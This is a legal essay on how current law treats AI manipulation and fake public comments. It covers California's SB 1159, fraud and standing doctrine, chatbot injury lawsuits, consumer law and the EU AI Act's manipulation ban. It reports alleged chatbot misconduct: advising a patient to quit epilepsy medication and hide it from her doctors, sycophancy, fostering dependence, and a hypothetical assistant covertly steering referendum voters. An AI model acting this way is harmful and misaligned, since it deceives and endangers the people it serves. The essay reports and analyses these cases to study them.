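Organised letter-writing is lawful and common. In the dispute over the Bay Area's appliance rules, the environmental group Earthjustice openly asked its supporters to send the regulator a letter defending the rules, on a page titled *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules*. Thousands of identical letters can be honest if each sender chose to send one. They show that many people agreed enough to click a button, which is weak but not false evidence of public opinion. A British service called Objector uses AI to write planning objections for residents. This may overwhelm planning officers, but the residents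 are real and do object.

Klink described his campaign in similar terms, as a way to make it easy for people to voice their concerns. If the three people who denied sending emails had forgotten doing so, his campaign would resemble Earthjustice's in that respect, although Earthjustice does not conceal who is behind its appeal. The text of a letter cannot show whether the person named on it sent it, so someone has to ask that person.

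California's legislature responded with Senate Bill 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The state's older bot law covers only deception meant to sell something or influence an election vote, so it did not apply to comments sent to regulators. The new law forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). It covers invented people as well as stolen names, and requires no proof that an official believed the message or that anybody lost money. People may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as they do not send far more than an ordinary person would. The section containing the ban sets no penalty.

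However, the ban covers only campaigns that use AI. A firm that pasted five templates under the names of dead people would not breach it. If Clevinger is right that AI did not write the South Coast emails, the campaign that prompted the bill would not have breached it either. The ban also does not require anyone to disclose who paid for a campaign.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill for a different reason. They argued that officials cannot tell whether letters are fake or part of a genuine mass campaign without questioning the senders, which could discourage real people from taking part. California's open meetings law lets people comment under an alias. The groups' objection is a serious one to screening every letter, but a weaker one to investigating an organiser after several people have disowned messages sent in their names.

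When an organiser uses real people's names without permission, those people each have a complaint of their own, but invented names belong to no one. A campaign that uses invented names still misleads the agency and makes genuine letters count for less. Each citizen's share of that loss is tiny, though, and few could prove that it affected them. The harm falls on the public as a whole, or on the procedure officials use to consult it.

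Criminal law already protects some procedures in this way. Stuffing a ballot box is a crime because it falsifies the count, even though it changes no voter's mind and may not change the result. Şimşek, in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, sees a limited role for criminal law against impersonation and electoral interference. The comparison with ballots is imperfect, because a regulator may lawfully side with the minority of commenters, while election officials must declare the candidate with more votes the winner. The comparison also does not help with the original referendum case, where the company steers real voters who then cast their own ballots, and the count is accurate.

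## What the law of fraud, injury and consumer protection covers

A voter in the referendum case who found out about the company's secret instruction probably could not sue successfully for fraud, undue influence, negligence or a defective product, because each claim requires something she cannot show. Consumer protection law comes closer to covering her case, because a regulator can act against a misleading practice without identifying anyone who lost money through it.

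### Fraud and undue influence

In England and the United States, a claimant in a fraud case must show that someone made a false statement to her, that he knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and that he meant her to act on it. She must also show that she relied on the statement and lost something as a result, usually money.

The company meant to influence its users, and many of them relied on what the assistant told them, but everything it told them was true. The voter's lawyer might answer that courts treat a half-truth as a false statement when what the speaker left out makes the rest misleading. If a seller mentions that his house flooded in 2019 but not that it flooded again in 2021 and 2023, he can't defend himself by proving that it flooded in 2019. If the voter asked for the main arguments on both sides and got only those for "yes", a court might treat the answer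 as a half-truth too.

The lack of any financial loss is a bigger obstacle. The company may have changed her vote, but a vote has no lawful price. Criminal law has a similar limit. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, prosecutors need not prove that anyone lost anything, but they must prove that the defendant intended a gain or loss in money or other property. The US federal wire fraud statute also protects only money and property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to a person's interest in having the information she needs for economic decisions, so it is unlikely to protect a voter's interest in information about her vote.

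A court can cancel a gift or contract obtained through undue influence, even if no one lied. For example, if a patient's gift to her doctor is so large that it calls for an explanation, English courts will presume that he abused her trust unless he can show that she decided freely. American courts have a similar doctrine.

The doctrine of undue influence lets a court undo a transaction but does not address the belief that led to it. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman who had joined a religious sisterhood and given it much of her fortune asked for the money back after leaving. The Court of Appeal in London thought the sisterhood's strict rules had kept her from deciding freely, but rejected her claim because she had waited too long. If she had sued in time, she could have recovered money, but the court would not have ruled on whether the sisterhood had manipulated her into its way of life.

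A court might one day decide that people trust a chat assistant as they trust an adviser, and the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues would give that view some support. But a vote is neither a gift nor a contract, and because ballots are secret, no judge could identify the voter's ballot paper and withdraw it. If the assistant had persuaded her to give £500 to a campaign run by the company, a court would at least have a transaction to cancel.

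### Injury and the rule on concrete harm

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and caused her damage by breaching it. A claimant under the law on defective products need not show carelessness, but must still show damage. Courts count physical injury, property damage and, in narrower circumstances, psychiatric illness as damage, but not a new opinion. The voter's claim would therefore fail even though the company acted deliberately and was obviously at fault.

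Even if Congress passed a law entitling every manipulated voter to $500, a voter might be unable to claim it in federal court. The US Constitution limits those courts to genuine disputes, so a claimant must have standing. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Statutory Claims*, this means showing a "concrete" injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a judgment could remedy.

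The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had wrongly labelled 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses, as Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action* explains. The Court applied a rule that Justice Kavanaugh summed up as "No concrete harm, no standing" (quoted by JD Supra). By five votes to four, it held that only those 1,853 people could claim damages for the false label. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen the mistake.

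The voter is in a better position than the 6,332, because the company's influence reached her. The Court also accepted that a harm can be concrete without being physical or financial, as long as it closely resembles one for which courts have traditionally given a remedy, such as damage to reputation. Her lawyer would have to show which of these traditional harms manipulation resembles. Fraud is the obvious candidate, but it traditionally requires a loss. According to Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021), the decision also restricted suits over "informational injuries", so a law that made companies disclose such instructions might not help her either.

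State courts set their own rules on who may sue, and a public authority can enforce a statute without having been injured itself. The rule in *TransUnion* therefore mainly blocks private claims in federal court, including the class actions that would make it worthwhile to sue over a small wrong done to each of a million people.

### Chatbot cases that end in injury

Damage-based law works better when influence leads to an injury that the law already recognises. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, took medication to control her epilepsy. According to the suit her parents filed against OpenAI on 27 October 2026, ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking it, advised her to hide the plan from her doctors and blamed possible seizure symptoms on other causes. She died in February 2026. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that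 she expressed worries about the plan at least 158 times, and that the chatbot attributed her doctors' advice to "risk aversion".

If the allegations are true, ChatGPT changed what Wan believed about her illness, but her parents are suing over her death. If she had believed the same things but kept taking her tablets out of habit, they would have had no wrongful death claim. The family's lawyers also argue that OpenAI could have prevented the death. Its published rules for its models forbid reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user wants, but its guidance on medical advice is less binding, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued. It had not yet answered the claim in court when the suit became public.

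The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, say he was harmed in a similar way. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users dependent on it, through a memory for intimate details, a human-like manner and heightened sycophancy. It also alleges that the chatbot validated Adam's darkest thoughts and drew him away from his family. The seven claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the death at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

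On 3 February 2026, a judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others and paused them until a trial judge could take over (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the court had not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

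Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play invented characters, in January 2026. He called its products defective and alleged that they encourage "suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation". Listing manipulation alongside the injuries is unusual, but the examples in the fuller complaint he filed later are mostly about physical danger. The Indian Express describes chatbots that told users to starve or cut themselves, and notes that it is unclear how the state obtained the conversations. The company says it puts users' safety first, and the suit is still pending.

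Because the injury in these cases is tangible, a court does not need to define manipulation. A jury can decide whether a careful company would have released a chatbot that helped a user with epilepsy give up her medication, without deciding whether the chatbot bypassed her reasoning. Lawyers can therefore bring a familiar claim, but the law does not address users who were steered in the same way and suffered no physical harm.

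Two suits from October 2026 come closer to treating a belief as the injury. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that ChatGPT psychologically manipulated them for months until they developed psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Psychosis often consists largely of false beliefs, but the law would compensate them for a diagnosable illness, which someone who merely came to believe an ordinary political falsehood would not have.

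A case against Google tests how much injury a claim requires. The parents of a 13-year-old girl say the company's Gemini chatbot diagnosed her with severe disorders and helped her plan her suicide, though she never attempted it. Common Dreams reports that they are suing for defective design and infliction of emotional distress, and under a California law on companion chatbots that took effect in 2026. Their claim still rests on the conversations' effect on her mental health.

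### Whether a chatbot is a product and whether its words are speech

The companies' main defences would matter at least as much in a case about belief. One is that a chatbot is a service. In the United States, strict liability generally applies to products, so if ChatGPT is a service, a claimant will normally have to prove carelessness. OpenAI is using this defence against 41 suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI should have warned the police about the killer's conversations. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the company asked a federal judge in November to dismiss the suits, arguing that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service and that the suits conflict with free speech.

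In the cases over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information it supplied (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A company that steered voters using only true statements could make a similar, stronger argument, because voting is lawful.

The best-known ruling on speech comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following an intense relationship with one of its chatbots. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The company argued that the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred these claims.

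On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. According to Legal Newsline, she thought the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, which is hard to reconcile with her doubt that the output was speech. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called the discussion "weird" and pointed to the words "at this stage".

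Conway had only declined to settle the free speech question so early in the case, but some commentators read more into the ruling. The law firm Akin titled its summary *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Conway never returned to the question, because Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, settled in January 2026. No appeal court reviewed her reasoning.

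Conway also treated the app as a product, but only so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction suits a complaint about missing age checks, but it would not help a voter who objects only to which ideas the assistant gave her.

### The verdict against Meta and Google

A Los Angeles jury made a similar distinction in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said features such as autoplay and recommendations kept her on the apps almost constantly and contributed to depression, suicidal thoughts and severe distress about her body. The jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of each was 70%, according to The Free Press Journal's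 *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026).

KGM's lawyers focused on design because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post on them. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial in June, writing that the case was about design and that she had told jurors not to base their decision on content, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*. Meta filed its appeal in July and Google said it would too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

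The strategy may succeed in thousands of similar cases, but it would do little for Ana, whose feed gave her the impression that the whole city was furious with its mayor. She could show that the ranking formula was a design choice, but to explain how it affected her, she would have to discuss the posts it selected, and that is where Section 230 and the First Amendment protect platforms most. Companies whose assistants write their own text have a weaker claim to Section 230 protection because nobody else posted the words.

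### Consumer protection law

Under consumer law, a practice can be illegal because of its likely effects, so an authority can act before anyone is hurt. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a national ban on deceptive and unfair practices, and the states have similar laws. The European Union's main rules are in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005.

| | US deception | US unfairness | EU directive, general test |
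|---|---|---|---|
| What the practice must be likely to do | Mislead consumers who are acting reasonably | Cause consumers substantial injury | Materially distort the average consumer's decisions about a product |
| What else the authority must show | The misleading point matters to a choice about a product | Consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and no benefit outweighs it | The trader fell short of the care expected of a professional |
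| Must it find a person who was misled or injured? | No | No | No |

The directive defines material distortion as a trader appreciably impairing a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes a decision about a product that she would not otherwise have made. This definition is close to what philosophers mean by manipulation. It also covers true statements, because a trader can mislead by leaving out information the consumer needs or by presenting accurate information deceptively.

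The directive goes further with a list of practices it always treats as unfair. For example, traders may not pose as ordinary consumers or pay for favourable media coverage without making that clear. An authority does not have to show that either practice affects anyone, so here European law comes close to punishing process harm. A firm that invented customers to praise its mattresses would break the rule, but a firm that invented residents to praise a housing proposal probably would not, because it is not selling the proposal to consumers.

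American unfairness law is less promising for manipulation because it requires a substantial injury. The Federal Trade Commission said in a 1980 policy statement that this usually means a loss of money or a risk to health or safety, and that emotional effects are not ordinarily enough. Deception law does not require a substantial injury, which may explain why public authorities rely on it so heavily. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act for misleading users and exposing children to harm. Meta said it would appeal.

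On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, the suits mainly allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states also present sycophancy as evidence that the company works to manipulate users and make them dependent. The states list damage to critical thinking among the harms. This is the closest any of the suits comes to epistemic disempowerment, but if OpenAI's safety claims were false, the states could win on the main charge without showing that anyone's thinking had suffered.

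### The average consumer and the personal message

The directive's average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. This is a legal standard rather than a statistic, so a judge can often apply it by reading an advertisement and imagining how such a person would understand it. The standard works because everyone sees the same advertisement, and it protects traders from liability for eccentric misunderstandings.

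The average-consumer test does not fit an assistant that says something different to each customer. Suppose an insurer's assistant has ten sales pitches, each of which persuades only a different tenth of the insurer's customers. If the assistant can work out in conversation which pitch suits each customer, it will persuade all of them. Yet a judge who read the ten pitches one at a time could reasonably find that none would distort the decisions of an average consumer.

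Real assistants gain far less from tailoring. In the *Levers* experiments, knowing about the user in advance barely made chatbots more persuasive, but conversations may have persuaded people more than fixed messages partly because the chatbot replied to what each person typed. The average consumer test is therefore most likely to miss what an assistant does in reply to a particular user, such as dismissing Bowen Wan's worries about her symptoms.

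European law can narrow the standard. If a trader targets a group, the test uses an average member of that group. The law also gives extra protection to people whose age, infirmity or credulity makes them clearly and foreseeably vulnerable, though it is doubtful whether temporarily anxious people are such a group. In 2024 the European Union's highest court accepted that even an average consumer may be subject to cognitive biases, meaning predictable errors in judgement. European Commission guidance from 2021 went furthest, suggesting that the benchmark for highly personalised practices could be the individual recipient.

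The guidance does not bind courts. If they followed it, an authority would have to establish how one particular person thinks and what she would otherwise have decided, an inquiry the average consumer test was largely meant to avoid. It may be easier to examine what all the conversations have in common. In the referendum case, a million users received different messages, but one secret instruction shaped them all, and a regulator could ask how that instruction was likely to affect users in general.

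### Beliefs that lead to no purchase

The larger difficulty is that these laws protect only decisions about products. The directive covers practices directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, and it protects decisions such as whether to buy, how to pay and whether to keep a purchase. American deception law likewise depends on whether the misleading point affects a choice about a product. If an assistant talks a woman out of her religion and then sells her a meditation course, both laws apply to the sale, but neither protects her decision about her religion.

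The boundary also exists because a regulator who could penalise misleading arguments about rent or God would have to decide which arguments mislead, and because free speech law gives political and religious expression its strongest protection. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, does not limit its ban on manipulative systems to purchases, though it requires significant harm.

Consumer law can still apply indirectly to the referendum case, because the assistant is itself a product. The European Commission interprets "transactional decision" broadly enough to include a decision to keep using an online service. If the company advertised the assistant as impartial, the secret instruction would make that claim false, and many users would presumably have chosen another assistant if they had known. Even without such a promise, a regulator could argue that the company left out something users needed to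 know when they chose the assistant. This is the strongest case against the company under the laws in this section. Facebook faced a similar case after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, based on its broken promises about data.

The company could also easily avoid this liability by adding a sentence to its terms of service saying that the assistant may reflect the company's views on public questions. A regulator might object that nobody reads the terms, but its case would be much weaker. Voters would be almost as easy to steer as before, because the warning would alert only those who read it. A political group that gave away its own chatbot and had nothing to sell might fall outside consumer law altogether.

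## The European ban on manipulative AI, element by element

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI, even when nothing is bought or sold. The voter in the referendum case would therefore not have to argue that the company misled her about its product. But the ban applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and a vote cast on one-sided information probably does not qualify as such harm. So the company's conduct could be lawful even if it met almost every other condition of the ban.

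The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the Act and began to apply on 2 February 2025. Two days later the EU's executive explained how it understands the text in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. On the Commission's reading, an authority has to establish four things:

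1. Someone has placed an AI system on the European market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision so that they decide differently.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

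A plausible causal link must also run from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

The Commission first proposed a narrower ban, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank. The original text covered only subliminal techniques, and only where the system was intended to change behaviour. The European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and unintended changes in behaviour.

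### Whose systems the ban covers

A company places a system on the market when it first supplies the system in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. The company in the referendum case does this if the city is in the EU. It is also a deployer under the Act because it runs the assistant itself. The ban would cover a political group that gave away its own chatbot and sold nothing, a case consumer law might miss. Releasing a system as open source does not exempt it from the ban. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties under the Act, and the Act does not cover systems built solely for scientific research.

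If the company had licensed its language model from a developer and only added the secret instruction, it would still be responsible for how it used the model, but the developer would have duties too. The European Commission expects developers to build in safeguards against misuse they can reasonably foresee and to forbid banned uses in their terms. It does not expect them to monitor everything their customers do, so a developer could easily miss one customer's hidden instruction.

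### Which techniques count

The Act does not define any of the techniques it names. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to register, words masked by other sounds, and "misdirection", which draws attention to some content so that people do not notice other content.

A court might well decide that leaving something out is not subliminal. The company's assistant seems to misdirect a voter when it reassures her about parking without mentioning that the school is full. But she could read every sentence it wrote and could have asked about the school herself, whereas nobody can choose to notice an image that lasts a few milliseconds.

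The Commission also counts a technique as subliminal if it can influence behaviour while the person is unaware of its effect on how she forms her values and opinions. Unnoticed influence on opinion can therefore be part of a banned technique. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this criterion highly subjective and expects it to be hard to apply.

Purposefully manipulative techniques are those that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. The Commission's examples include background sound that makes users anxious and messages tailored to a person's weaknesses. The ban also protects people who notice the influence but cannot resist it, according to recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Susser and colleagues would call such influence coercion.

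Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The company's assistant never says anything false, but it could still mislead. When the Commission discusses distorted decisions, it cites a consumer case in which the Court of Justice accepted that accurate information can mislead because of how a trader presents it. If the same applies to deceptive techniques, a one-sided selection of true facts could be deceptive, especially if voters thought the assistant was neutral.

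Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that the Act misses outputs that are accurate but misleading, such as a selective account of other people's opinions. The Commission's reading of the Act partly addresses this objection, but courts don't have to follow it.

The company would find it hard to present its conduct as lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as influence that is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information and lets people judge for themselves. A language course may even use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree. A business may analyse its customers' emotions with their knowledge to improve its service, but it manipulates them if it does so secretly to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

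The Commission adds that persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. This is a poor test for politics, where a campaigner may honestly ask a landlord to vote for lower rents, against the landlord's own financial interest.

### The dispute over "purposefully"

The European Commission reads the Act's ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques as covering manipulation that no human intended. An AI system may learn manipulative habits from its training data, and the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues on this point. It may also learn them from human feedback, as sycophantic assistants learn to agree with their users. The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider took suitable precautions where significant harm was reasonably likely. A chatbot's accidental factual errors may also fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider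 has warned users about them and the system is not meant for sensitive uses such as elections.

Li and colleagues read the same word as requiring "absolute proof of manipulative purpose". On that reading, the ban would rarely cover a sycophantic assistant, because the assistant's behaviour comes from training, not from a plan to manipulate anyone.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, offers a third interpretation, that a developer intends any outcome it could reasonably foresee. He bases this interpretation on a recital in the Parliament's 2023 draft of the Act, and he admits that it is circular.

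The wording does not settle the dispute. The ban covers techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so it clearly does not require an intention to change anyone's decision. But those words describe the distortion, while "purposefully" describes the technique. A company might deliberately play sounds that make its users anxious, hoping only that they will stay longer, and unintentionally push them into bad investments. If the ban required a deliberate technique but not an intended distortion, both expressions would keep their ordinary meaning. The Commission's reading gives "purposefully" little effect. It also fits badly with the Commission's view that authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are high.

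The Commission's best argument comes from the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers systems that pursue implicit objectives. If a system can have an objective that nobody programmed, it might also manipulate purposefully. But Krook points out that the UK Supreme Court and the German Federal Patent Court have refused to recognise an AI as an inventor, so judges may be equally reluctant to attribute a purpose to one.

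In practice, the Commission and Krook would both ask whether the company could have foreseen the problem and what it did about it, which is close to asking whether it was negligent. Their disagreement doesn't affect the referendum case, because the company wrote the instruction and knew its purpose. It would matter if the assistant had simply agreed with everybody.

The dispute may also not extend to deception. In the phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", it is unclear whether "purposefully" applies to both adjectives, and the Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category and leaves that word out.

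### When influence distorts a decision

The Act borrows the idea of material distortion from consumer law but applies it to any decision, including a vote. The Commission says that to make an informed decision, people must know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed a similar test while the Act was still a draft, requiring comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence and the absence of manipulation. The last requirement would make the ban partly circular, because whether a decision was informed is itself part of the Act's test for banned manipulation.

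The voter did not know about the secret instruction, so she did not know how the assistant might affect her. By the Commission's definition, her decision was not fully informed, however much she had read about housing. Taken literally, though, the definition means that almost no decision people reach with a chatbot is fully informed, since few users know how chatbots influence them. The word "appreciably" has to exclude trivial cases, so the Commission requires a substantial effect on people's ability to decide.

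Authorities will usually consider how a technique affects the average member of the group it targets. If a system tailors its messages closely to each person, they may consider its effect on particular individuals instead. This lets them address a case such as an insurer whose ten sales pitches each persuade a different tenth of its customers.

Most voters in the referendum case probably did not change sides, but that does not necessarily protect the company. The authority does not have to show that any fixed share of people changed their minds. The European Commission also treats an intention to distort behaviour as enough for this part of the ban, and the company designed its instruction to win votes.

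The result is different for users whose opinions changed but who never voted. The Commission mentions the forming of opinions and beliefs, but only as part of how people come to a decision. If a chatbot convinces a man that the mayor is corrupt and he does nothing about it, the chatbot has changed his belief but not his behaviour. Manipulation that changes only beliefs therefore falls outside the ban, whether or not it causes harm.

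### Significant harm

The Commission identifies the main types of harm as physical, psychological, financial and economic. Its list does not include false beliefs or the loss of a fair say in a public decision. Broader harm to society may compound the listed harms, but the Commission does not treat it as a substitute for them. The Commission's examples show how much harm matters to whether the ban applies. The examples in the middle column would still have to meet the ban's other conditions.

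| System | Could fall within the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Health chatbot | Encourages users to exercise to excess without rest or water, so that some risk a heart attack | Uses subliminal techniques to help smokers quit |
| Companion chatbot | Makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour | Keeps users engaged through a human-like manner, without causing unhealthy dependency |
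| Impersonation | Copies a relative's voice to carry out a scam | Imitates phishing attacks to train people in security |
| Commercial service | Sells fraudulent products that cause large losses | Detects listeners' moods and recommends matching songs, but not too many depressing ones |

In the smoking example, the chatbot bypasses people's reasoning, so El-Sayed and colleagues would call this a process harm even though the smokers end up healthier. The AI Act permits it because nobody is significantly worse off. Other laws may still apply, but under Article 5(1)(a), bypassing someone's reasoning is unlawful only when it leads to further harm.

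To decide whether a harm is significant, the European Commission considers how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A larger number of victims can make a harm more serious, but the effect on each individual must still be material and significant. Many slight harms to individuals would therefore not add up to a significant one, although Akbulut and colleagues think they can add up to a significant harm to society as a whole.

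Someone trying to bring the referendum case within the ban could make three arguments:

- The result might cost somebody money. If the proposal passes, new buildings could lower the value of a nearby house, and the ban covers harm to third parties. But the company's 50,000 extra supporters might not have decided the vote, and other residents would gain from cheaper housing. To call the result harmful, a regulator would have to decide whether the housing policy was a bad one.
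- Voters might be distressed when they discover what the company did. But that distress would come from the discovery, and the ban requires harm that results from the distorted behaviour.
- The company has damaged democracy, which the Act names among the values it protects. This is the most natural complaint, and the Commission itself lists elections among the sensitive contexts in which false information is likely to have serious consequences.

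The third argument probably fails too, because the Commission defines significant harm in terms of people's health and their financial and economic interests. Its examples involving political views mostly end in violence or mental illness. In one, a chatbot exploits migrants' discontent and pushes them towards extremism, including violence against others. In another, misinformation aimed at poor communities leads to polarisation and possibly to injuries and deaths.

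European data protection law restricts automated decisions that have a legal or similarly "significant effect" on someone. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that profiling voters for political targeting could have such an effect without causing "significant harm" under the AI Act, a distinction that fits the referendum case.

The ban is much better suited to a case like Bowen Wan's, in which the alleged result was a death. But Krook expects significant harm to be difficult to prove even when someone's health suffers. A chatbot can deepen a user's depression over months of conversations, none of which seems important. The Act allows for harm that accumulates over time, but an authority would still have to separate the chatbot's contribution from everything else in the user's life.

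### The causal link

An authority only has to show a plausible link between the technique and a change in behaviour, without proving that any particular person was affected. It can rely on scientific knowledge and on information about how the system affects people in real life, so experiments on persuasion by chatbots could serve as evidence.

The authority also has to consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm and took reasonable steps to prevent it. The European Commission excludes harm caused by outside events the company could not have foreseen, such as a crisis in the user's private life. It also recommends that companies tell users how a system works and what its limits are, which would make a complaint harder to sustain.

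In the referendum case, the authority could fairly easily link the instruction to the votes, because the company chose the side and experiments have shown that chatbots with a hidden goal can change opinions on public policy. But it would also have to link those votes to a significant harm, and that link is missing.

### People who are easier to exploit

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but an authority does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The law assumes that such people are less able to protect themselves. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for completing increasingly dangerous challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and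 software that targets people in poor neighbourhoods with advertisements for predatory loans and similar products.

The categories are narrower than ordinary ideas of vulnerability. The Commission says that temporary unemployment or debt may count as an economic situation, but loneliness does not, because it can happen to anyone. A ban on a chatbot that exploits lonely people would have to rest on Article 5(1)(a) instead. Neither ban would help a poor or elderly voter in the referendum case, because both require significant harm.

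### Enforcement and the Commission's review

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, a year and a half after the bans took effect. Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that also checks product safety. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to believe a company has broken the rules. The voter could therefore complain without having lost anything, unlike someone suing for damages in an American federal court, but she would receive no compensation under the AI Act. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million.

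Invented reports of "first fines" under the AI Act circulate online, so a report is weak evidence of a real case unless it identifies the authority and its decision. Official experience with the ban is also limited. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) was its first review of the bans and appeared in May, before the authorities could enforce them. Most member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the list of banned practices, and nine confirmed this in writing. They thought it was too early to judge because the bans had produced so few concrete cases.

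The Commission also consulted the public and received 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% of them proposed further bans, including one on AI-generated personas in political messaging. The Commission did not adopt that proposal, listing it among those that did not appear to meet the threshold for a ban at this stage. The invented neighbours who might join a forum before the housing vote therefore remain subject only to the existing rules. Under the guidelines, impersonating a real person can count as a deceptive technique, and inventing people might too, but an authority would again have to find significant harm.

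The Commission has put two other recurring concerns on its list for monitoring. One is dark patterns (designs that trick or pressure users into choices they did not intend) and addictive design. The other is companion and mental-support chatbots. The Commission believes the existing bans potentially cover the most harmful examples of both.

The review also examined 3,791 AI incidents reported from January 2024 to May 2025. A significant number involved political disinformation, mostly deepfakes. The Commission concluded that the bans could cover some of the systems involved if all the conditions were met, including the requirement of harm. It also identified a possible gap in Article 5 for systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. The ban on manipulation does not cover these systems because they do not manipulate the victims into harmful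 behaviour.

When the review appeared, EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission had proposed in November 2025. According to the Commission, the proposal would have postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, which must meet extra safety requirements before companies can sell them. A new ban on sexual images could close the gap that the review identified, but the ban on manipulation would still require significant harm.

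The high-risk rules are relevant to the referendum case because they list AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. A system can fall into this category without anyone having to show harm. The company can still operate the system, but has to manage the risks, keep records and provide for human oversight.

A secret sponsor might avoid even these duties. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and the company would be unlikely to mention its secret instruction there. The Commission plans to clarify in separate guidelines which systems used for political disinformation count as high-risk.

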